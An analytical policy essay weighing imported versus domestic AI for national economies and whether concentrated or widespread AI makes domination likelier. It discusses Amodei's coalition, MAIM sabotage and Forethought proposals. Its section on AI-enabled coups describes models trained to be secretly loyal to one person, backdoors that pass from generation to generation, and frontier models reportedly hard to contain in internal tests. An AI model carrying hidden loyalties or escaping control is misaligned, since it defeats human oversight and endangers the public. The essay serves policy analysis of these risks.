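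Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher income per person tends to use Claude 0.7% more per person. A country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much per person. Using the same data, Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, argues that this relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If so, a middle-income government can't easily blame its citizens' low use of AI on national income, because other countries with similar incomes use it more.

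The Anthropic Economic Index may show that use is becoming more concentrated. The top 20 countries' share of per-person use rose from 45% to 48% in what appears to be the next edition, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower wage tasks*. But the index leaves out people who use competitors' products, so a country where most people use DeepSeek would barely appear in it, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

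Anthropic (2026) found that the share of Claude use devoted to coursework is highest in the poorest countries, while the share devoted to personal use is highest in rich ones. Help with coursework may bring economic gains years later, once the students have jobs, or it may bring none if they use Claude instead of learning the material.

Counts of firms come closer to measuring economic use. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that about 23% of formal firms in India and 43% in the United States say they use AI at all, and the gap is wider for advanced uses. Firms that have not adopted AI mostly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs. Few seem to be waiting for the best model, so a decision in Washington about who gets Mythos 5.2 makes little difference to a textile company that doesn't know how to use a free model.

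### The IMF's model of the world economy

Economists have had to rely mostly on models to estimate how much income countries gain from using AI. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), a working paper by Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), assigns each part of the world a productivity boost. The boost depends on exposure (how much of a country's work AI could affect), preparedness (which includes digital infrastructure, skills and regulation), and access to data and to the technology itself, including chips. The economists then put these boosts into a model with many sectors, in which prices, trade, investment and exchange rates adjust over time.

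"The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap", a 2025 IMF working paper, finds that AI widens income gaps between countries. The effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than twice that in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access narrow the difference in the model but are unlikely to remove it, because rich countries have more of the office and professional work that AI can speed up.

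In the model, AI also weakens the usual tendency of a successful economy's currency to gain in real terms. Productivity has usually grown fastest in goods that countries trade, such as cars. Wages then rise throughout the economy, including for barbers and teachers who are no more productive than before, so local services become more expensive and the currency gains in real terms. AI instead greatly raises productivity in services that people mostly buy within their own country, such as healthcare and education, which makes those services cheaper. The main beneficiaries are therefore local patients and customers, wherever the AI came from.

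The weakness of any such model is that it assumes the size of the productivity boosts. If the model ties productivity to exposure and preparedness, and both are higher in rich countries, rich countries will almost inevitably come out ahead. The model is more useful for comparing policies. It suggests that a poor country gains from better access, but that chips alone won't make up for missing skills and unreliable electricity.

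### The UNDP's warning

For about fifty years, many poorer countries in Asia and the Pacific had been catching up in income, health and education. *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a report by the United Nations Development Programme, warns that unmanaged AI could reverse this trend, because countries with good infrastructure, skills and government will gain early, while others may face disruption first. The report also finds gaps within countries, with women's jobs nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's.

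The UNDP estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth and raise productivity by up to 5% in sectors such as health and finance. Over a decade, that extra growth would make the region's economy about 22% larger than it would otherwise be. Productivity gains of up to 5% in some sectors seem too small to produce that, so the growth estimate probably depends on much larger effects elsewhere. By comparison, the IMF has said that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years if conditions are right, according to Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era*. Even allowing for differences between the regions, governments could not safely base budgets on the UNDP's growth estimate.

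### What the 2026 evidence adds

The World Bank is more hopeful about poor countries, at least in tone. It says AI could let them do in ten years what might otherwise take a hundred. *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. It puts 4.5% of jobs in developing economies at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries.

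Those figures describe what AI could do to existing jobs, not what employers have done. In the full report, the World Bank expects productivity to rise much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if exposure and adoption stay at their current levels, which is close to the IMF's conclusion. But developing countries use AI less than their mix of jobs would predict, so part of the gap comes from things a government can change.

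The evidence on hiring is firmer. In South Asia, AI has reduced monthly job listings by about 20% in the most exposed white-collar occupations where it can readily replace people. The effect was stronger in firms with ties to foreign customers than in local firms. This is worrying for countries that sell office work abroad, because a worker in Manila or Cairo can lose a job when an American bank automates its customer service, even if the Philippines or Egypt hasn't adopted AI. Such jobs can matter to an economy even when they are few. In Kenya, the most exposed knowledge services provided 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019.

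AI also changes how a country divides its income. Early evidence from the European Union, which the World Bank cites, links each doubling of a region's AI innovation to a fall of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in workers' share of income, which averaged 52%. The fall is small, and the evidence concerns places that invent AI more than places that import it. But an importing country could see a similar fall if companies keep the savings from AI instead of passing them on in wages or lower prices.

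None of these studies measures how much richer AI has made one country than another. The World Bank says the wider effects of better services haven't been measured either, and most adoption began only two or three years ago.

### Import or build: a worked example

The overall effects are uncertain, so this example shows which numbers would matter to a single country. All amounts are invented, and each covers one year.

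Suppose a country pays foreign suppliers $2 billion for AI services, and its companies and ministries spend $3 billion on training staff and changing how they work. If they produce $10 billion more as a result, the country is $5 billion better off, even though it has a $2 billion trade deficit in AI and no AI company of its own.

The country could instead build its own system. This would cost $4 billion a year, because the country would have to pay for its own chips, power and researchers and would have fewer customers to share the cost. The salaries count as a cost because the researchers would otherwise do other useful work. The domestic system would be somewhat worse than the imported one, so it would add $8 billion of output. After the same $3 billion for training and reorganisation, the country would gain $1 billion. Building would beat importing only if it brought more than $4 billion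 in further benefits, such as exports or skills that spread to other industries.

The foreign fee would have to triple, from $2 billion to $6 billion, for the two options to come out equal.

A cutoff does more damage than a price rise because organisations can't quickly go back to their old methods. Suppose that in a year without AI the country loses the $10 billion gain, saves the fee, still bears the $3 billion in adjustment costs, and suffers $9 billion of disruption. It ends the year $12 billion worse off than if it had never adopted AI. A third option is to import as before but keep an open-weight model on local chips as a backup. This costs $0.5 billion a year on standby. In a year when the country has to run the backup, it costs another $2 billion and preserves $7 billion of the extra output.

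| Choice | Ordinary year | Year with a cutoff | Average with a 5% yearly risk | Average with a 25% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import, no backup | +$5 billion | –$12 billion | +$4.2 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Import, with backup | +$4.5 billion | +$1.5 billion | +$4.4 billion | +$3.8 billion |
| Build | +$1 billion | +$1 billion | +$1 billion | +$1 billion |

Without a backup, importing is better than building until the risk of a year-long cutoff reaches about 24% a year. A backup is worth having once that risk exceeds roughly 3.6%. With these numbers, building is never better than importing with a backup, even if a cutoff is certain, because a country with a backup still avoids the cost of developing its own model. The table also slightly overstates the benefit of building, since a domestic system that uses foreign chips would suffer too if the cutoff covered hardware.

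The backup also protects the country against a supplier that uses its dependence to raise prices. Without an alternative, a cutoff would leave the country $12 billion down, so it would be better off paying anything up to $19 billion for one more year of service than losing it. With the backup, it would pay at most $5 billion. So the backup can be worth its cost even if nobody ever cuts the country off.

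Different assumptions can favour building. If foreign models handled the local language badly, a domestic one might add $12 billion of output instead of $8 billion, and would then match importing in an ordinary year. Ten countries that shared one system might each pay far less than $4 billion. A country whose backup relies on other people's open-weight models also needs those developers to keep releasing new ones. If the open models fell so far behind that they preserved only $2 billion of output instead of $7 billion, a year on the backup would leave the country $3.5 billion worse off, and building would look better as the risk of a cutoff rose.

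In many countries, the most valuable investments are those that make imported AI useful. The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt AI first, then adapt it to local languages, data and institutions, and only later try to advance it, while keeping their systems compatible with several suppliers. In the example, if better training and electricity raised the annual gain from imported AI from $10 billion to $13 billion, the extra $3 billion would be worth more than getting the foreign service for free.

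## Whether concentration or spread makes domination more likely

A country can benefit from imported AI and still lose control of its future if someone with much stronger AI sets out to dominate it. The threat could come from a foreign state, a company, or a few people who have taken over a government. Guarding against one of these threats can strengthen another. If only a few trusted partners have the best models, a hostile state will find it harder to catch up, but everyone else will find it harder to resist those partners.

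### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the best-known case for deliberately concentrating AI. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that backed it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become more isolated, until they were better off accepting the offer than competing.

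Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* restated the plan in June 2026 and added detail about membership. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression at home. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and less democratic countries could join later if they met the standards.

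The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power.
2. The leader may be able to use its AI to build better AI, so its lead could become very hard to close.
3. An authoritarian government with such a lead could repress its own people permanently and might dominate other countries.
4. A coalition of democracies would use the lead better and share the benefits.
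5. Democracies can get there first by withholding chips.

Democracies should therefore build a decisive lead together and keep it from governments that will not meet their standards.

Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Today's half-year lead over China is much smaller than the plan needs, but it could matter far more if AI takes over most AI research.

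The account of what an autocrat could do with AI is more persuasive. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and censors, and some of those people refuse the worst orders. As Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, AI could replace them with swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that reads everyone's messages and picks out the disloyal, and propaganda tailored to each person over years. But a government could use AI this way without starting out as a dictatorship.

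Amodei accepts that democracies could misuse AI too. His essay's list of those most likely to do so puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centres and AI companies. Democracies normally have safeguards that prevent their armies and spies from acting against their own people. These safeguards work partly because such operations take many people, but AI tools need very few people to operate them. Amodei adds that some of the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. The essay therefore proposes limits, including a ban on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home and a requirement that running a drone army take more than a handful of people.

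The remaining argument is that if some bloc is bound to get a decisive lead, it is better for democracies that respect those limits to have it than for the Chinese government to. Someone who thinks that nobody needs a decisive lead can accept this and still reject the plan. Amodei replies that a balance of power could be grim too, because the world might split into blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, that can't conquer one another but can crush their own people.

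### When a trusted partner changes

In practice, a coalition's lead belongs to whichever member has the models and the chips. At present that is the United States, whose government cut off every ally from Anthropic's best models in June. The magazine Current Affairs attacked Amodei's plan on this ground, arguing that it would give terrible powers to the American military and whoever commands it.

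The Decoder made the narrower point that Claude runs on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to track down migrants. This doesn't show that Claude does the tracking, and The Decoder grants that it crosses none of Amodei's red lines. But the same companies supply both the soldiers who face foreign autocrats and the officers who police people at home.

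Britain's experience with nuclear weapons shows that a trusted partner can lose access to a technology even when the leading country remains friendly. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. The agreement was secret, and most members of Congress had never heard of it when, in 1946, they passed the McMahon Act, which stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, tested its own bomb in 1952, and regained close cooperation only in 1958. The United States had changed its mind about how much an ally should have, and Britain could not hold it to the deal.

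An ally that joins Amodei's coalition should therefore ask for things Washington can't withdraw overnight, such as chips in its own data centres. The ally also gives up some bargaining power by helping to isolate the other suppliers it could turn to.

### Whether the plan would start a race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *The Hopium Wars* that the plan defeats itself because if the West openly seeks superiority, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark thinks developers are closer to building AI that can do essentially all human mental work than to knowing how to control it. The winner would therefore lose along with everyone else, so he calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. He would have each country press ahead with AI that people can control and ban the rest until its makers can show quantitatively that it is safe,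 as jet engine makers must. Each country would adopt such rules out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty.

Whether self-interest is enough depends on how likely disaster is. In an invented example, a country values dominating at 100, a world in which neither side dominates at 70, being dominated at 20, and a disaster at 0. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning unless disaster comes first. If only one side races, it wins unless disaster comes first, and the chance of disaster is half as high because that side has less need to hurry.

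| Chance of disaster if both race | Both hold back | You race, they hold back | Both race | You hold back, they race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 85 | 42 | 17 |
| 70% | 70 | 65 | 18 | 13 |
| 90% | 70 | 55 | 6 | 11 |

At a 30% risk, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. At 70%, each side does better by keeping a deal only if the other keeps it too. The risk must be above 80% before holding back is the better choice whatever the other side does. Tegmark writes as if the world were in the bottom row. Amodei, who disagrees that disaster is the likely result, writes as if it were in the top row or at an even lower risk.

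At the lower levels of risk, whether the deal holds depends largely on whether each side can check what the other is doing. If the other side quickly rejoined the race after a breach, a cheat in the top row could expect 42 instead of 85, and the deal would hold. Amodei is generally sceptical that such cooperation is possible, except perhaps against biological weapons, which even dictators don't want terrorists to have.

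### One project or several

Another argument for concentration applies whatever country the developers are in. Companies hurry because a competitor might develop advanced AI first. With fewer competitors, they would have less reason to hurry and could spend the extra time on safety. Taken to its conclusion, this argument favours merging all the Western developers into one project.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, examines the effects of merging Western AGI projects into one. A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though regulation could achieve some of this on its own. But competition also has safety benefits, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and want to appear more responsible.

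Combining American AI efforts into one project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all the American chips might lengthen the US lead, which would let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try harder to steal the weights, and a project that politicians had created to beat China would be hard to pause. The effect on security is just as uncertain. One project is easier to guard than several but more tempting to attack, and a big enough project could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

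Merging AI projects would more clearly concentrate power. A single project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct and no commercial reason to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the government. Its founders could write checks and balances into its charter, but officials could remove those more easily than a company could get rid of a competitor. Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that merging would probably do more harm than good.

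That seems right on the evidence available, because a merger would mainly reduce the race among Western companies, which is the one Western law can slow anyway. But the number of developers may fall without anyone planning it. Forethought notes that a market can support two projects if it brings in more than twice what one costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together still spend far more than they take in, so the number of developers depends partly on investors' willingness to keep funding them. If one company won all the other's customers, it would pay more to serve them but would pay for only one research programme.

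A later note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively prefers a project run by several democracies, including the United States, to a US government project, regulated private companies or a global project under the UN. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that control should be shared because the first project to build AGI might grow into something like a world government. Its founding terms should therefore be temporary, with fixed voting power for each member and major benefits for countries outside the project. A time limit is a good idea, but by the time it expired, the project might be too powerful for anyone to make it give up control.

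### How a few people could take over

A coup has always needed helpers. Officers have to win over soldiers, and a president who wants to rule illegally needs civil servants to cooperate. In a mature democracy, most soldiers and civil servants would refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways AI much more capable than today's could remove this obstacle.

An institution could replace its staff with AI that obeys the person at the top. This could happen without a plot. For example, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots might then obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

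The head of an AI company could order its AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to that one person. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until secretly loyal models were running military equipment. Researchers can already plant backdoors in models. Forethought considered these basic and easy to discover in 2025, but outside auditors might miss more sophisticated ones if their AI was weaker than the company's.

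If a small group had exclusive access to models far better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning, it could break into an army's robots without having any authority over them. It would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units did not intervene.

No army or government has yet handed AI enough of its work for loyal or secretly loyal systems to seize a country, and Forethought doesn't estimate how likely that is. Exclusive access is the nearest of the three risks, because a developer need only build a system and keep it to itself. A coup in the leading AI country would also matter to other countries, since whoever staged it would inherit that country's lead. The French and Indian governments, for example, therefore have a direct interest in who can give orders inside an American AI company.

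The danger of a coup is highest when one person or group has a capability, while the danger from terrorists is highest when everybody has it. Sharing with several trusted holders reduces both, so Forethought recommends different levels of access for different capabilities. It says developers should usually share skill at planning and strategy widely. Hacking skill should go first to people who defend critical systems, with several parties watching how they use it. Several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons, and employees and outside auditors should have the AI that is best at AI research. Withholding a capability from everyone is safe only if nobody can get around the restriction, because anyone who did would be its only holder.

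### Rivals that check one another

The argument for spread also starts from the premise that a would-be ruler of the world needs helpers and victims who can't resist. Such a ruler has to overpower everyone else. If AI is spread so that many countries and organisations have comparable systems, they can use drones to defend against drones and repair their software as fast as others find the flaws. On this argument, spreading AI makes domination less likely.

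Amodei agrees with much of this, writing that defending against AI-armed states requires comparably powerful AI. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would be an adequate substitute. Even if AI could not disable them, a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment to threaten retaliation.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that countries with the same model would have comparable power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that power depends on the number of chips as well as the quality of the model. Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. If the United States ran that many copies of a model on its 72% of the world's AI compute, China could run about 14 million copies on its 10%, and a country with 0.5% could run about 700,000.

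A small country doesn't need as many copies of a model as its attacker to defend itself. It needs only to make conquest not worth the losses, and 700,000 copies working as tireless experts could repair a lot of software. But it would have little hope of designing and building drones faster than its attacker. Publishing a model's weights therefore equalises access to AI much more than it equalises power. Spreading chips would equalise power more, but governments are much less willing to do that.

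A balance among governments can also leave their citizens defenceless. If AI reaches every ministry but no court, newspaper or opposition party, every government gains power over its own citizens. Amodei suggests that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have a right to advice from AI at least as good as the AI the government uses in that case. Such a right would help balance power within a country, which no export policy can do.

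More holders also mean more chances for accidents and for the kinds of misuse that published weights allow. If each of five developers had an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be nearly 10%. The true figures are unknown, and a runaway model would be less dangerous if others had systems strong enough to contain it.

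### Favouring defence

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a way to get the benefits of spread with less of the danger. He calls it d/acc, in which "acc" means accelerating technology and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He argues that where attack is easy, people need a strong ruler to protect them, who may then dominate them. They can stay free without one where defence is easy, as it was in the mountains of Switzerland. Buterin therefore wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software, air filtering, early detection of outbreaks and tools for checking information.

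Like Toner's adaptation buffers, the approach suits software better than biology. As Amodei points out, a disease spreads by itself, whereas tests, vaccines and treatment need organising for huge numbers of people. Even in software, the backlog of unpatched flaws shows that defence can fall behind. Funders can favour defence by paying for better air filters, but frontier developers build general-purpose models, which speed up attack and defence together.

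In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin added an emergency measure in case defence is not enough. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the three bodies could pause AI everywhere but not in one country alone. However, manufacturers would have to build this requirement into the chips, and the United States and China would have to accept that outsiders could stop their most important industry.

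### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states prevent domination by threatening to sabotage each other's attempts at it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that rivals have a strong reason to stop a state that is close to superintelligence, because it might dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and they might all suffer if it doesn't.

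Rivals also have the means to stop a state that seeks dominance through AI. They could begin with spying, move on to secretly corrupting a training run, then attack a data centre's power or cooling over the internet, and as a last resort fire missiles at it. A state that expects this will not try. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same reasoning against a secret American project to build superintelligence first, because the project would need an enormous data centre that China would see and not ignore. To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection.

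If MAIM worked, it would stop any bloc, including Amodei's coalition, from getting a decisive lead. Critics doubt it would work, mainly because AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that matter for deterrence.

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, criticises the proposal's red lines in *Refining MAIM* as unclear and impossible to monitor. For example, Claude has done a growing share of Anthropic's research, but it is hard to say when in 2026 a frightened rival should have attacked, and the public knows the figures only because Anthropic chose to publish them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot reliably watch each other's progress. A state with poor information might miss a real attempt at domination, or attack a data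 centre doing nothing unusual.

Sabotage also deters only if it can stop the project, whereas nuclear weapons threaten a punishment that hurts however far the enemy has got. If a state is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by two months, it is still ahead and now has a grievance. MIRI questions whether sabotage could block progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that the victim may not know who was responsible and may be unsure whether it can retaliate.

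*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds some merit in MAIM, because mutual deterrence slows both sides while a race speeds them up. But it argues that sabotage would probably delay AI progress at most, and warns that the threats could lead to war. If developers made their systems very hard to hack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. This puts MAIM at odds with d/acc, because deterrence by sabotage has to become more violent as the world's computers become more secure.

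In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect capable states to threaten sabotage if they think their survival is at stake, whether or not MAIM is adopted. They offer MAIM as a way to make that impulse less dangerous. Their prediction is plausible, and it makes inspections and agreed limits worth pursuing even for someone who thinks the deterrent would fail.

MAIM would do little for most countries, because only a few states could carry out the threat of sabotage. It also depends on AI staying concentrated in a few large, vulnerable sites, because nobody can sabotage weights that thousands of people have downloaded. And it could do nothing about a president or chief executive who uses AI to seize power at home, unless other states noticed in time.

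### Models that only their makers can use

All these plans assume that governments decide who has the best AI. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Those models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

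Withholding a dangerous model is reasonable, but it also gives the developer exclusive access to it. Even allies in a trusted-partner scheme can't use a model that its developer won't release to anyone. In 2025 Forethought noted that companies were already using models internally for months before releasing them, and warned that this delay would matter more as progress sped up. If a company uses a withheld model for its own research, its lead over everyone else can grow, whatever governments have decided about exports or open weights.

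Existing rules are mostly tied to a model's release. The American system of voluntary early access covers the weeks before a release, so it doesn't cover a model that a company keeps internal. California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported, goes further and requires large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing of the largest models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with a government power to block deployment. If that power covered only public release, blocking a model would leave its developer as the only company that had it.

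Amodei also worries that it will soon be unsafe for either governments or companies to hold AI without checks on both. Anthropic has an independent trust to hold it to its mission, and Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use huge amounts of compute without accounting for it. These promises would be more credible if outsiders could see records of who used the internal models and for what.

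### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies protect against different people, so a government that adopts only one leaves a gap.

| Remedy | Whom it restrains most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared oversight | Company leaders and officials with exclusive access | The overseers may all answer to one government |
| Several developers | A developer that hides or hoards capabilities | They may race, and each can have an accident |
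| Guaranteed access | A leader that would keep its best models to itself | Access to a model is not access to enough chips |
| International agreement | A state that seeks a decisive lead | Members may cheat or leave |

Shared oversight works best when the overseers have different loyalties. Forethought recommends that developers tell employees, officials, outside auditors and legislators from every major party what their internal models can do and who is using them for what. It also favors sharing some of this information with allied countries where possible. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, so that hidden loyalties in one company's AI could not give anyone control of the whole force. Forethought suggests countries could share decisions under something like the Quebec Agreement, although that agreement lasted only until the stronger partner lost interest.

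Guaranteed access can go well beyond a promise not to cut customers off. Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell cheap API access to models close to its best. The project would also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips). If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the buyers would never be more than about a year behind. This is one of the few proposals that directly limits the size of a lead. It conflicts with keeping weights secure, though, because thieves could steal them from any buyer. The proposal would help other countries only if the leader's government allowed sales to them.

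Britain has made the newest proposal for an agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a good place to try because it includes the United States and, unlike the G7, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. But it works by consensus, so any member can weaken the text.

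Human control offers little protection against domination because it doesn't specify which humans, and a general whose robots obey every order would count. The parts about disclosure and independent checks would offer more protection, especially if they covered models that companies use internally and let inspectors from more than one country examine them. Britain could begin without waiting for the G20, since Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and a British law could apply to it. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.
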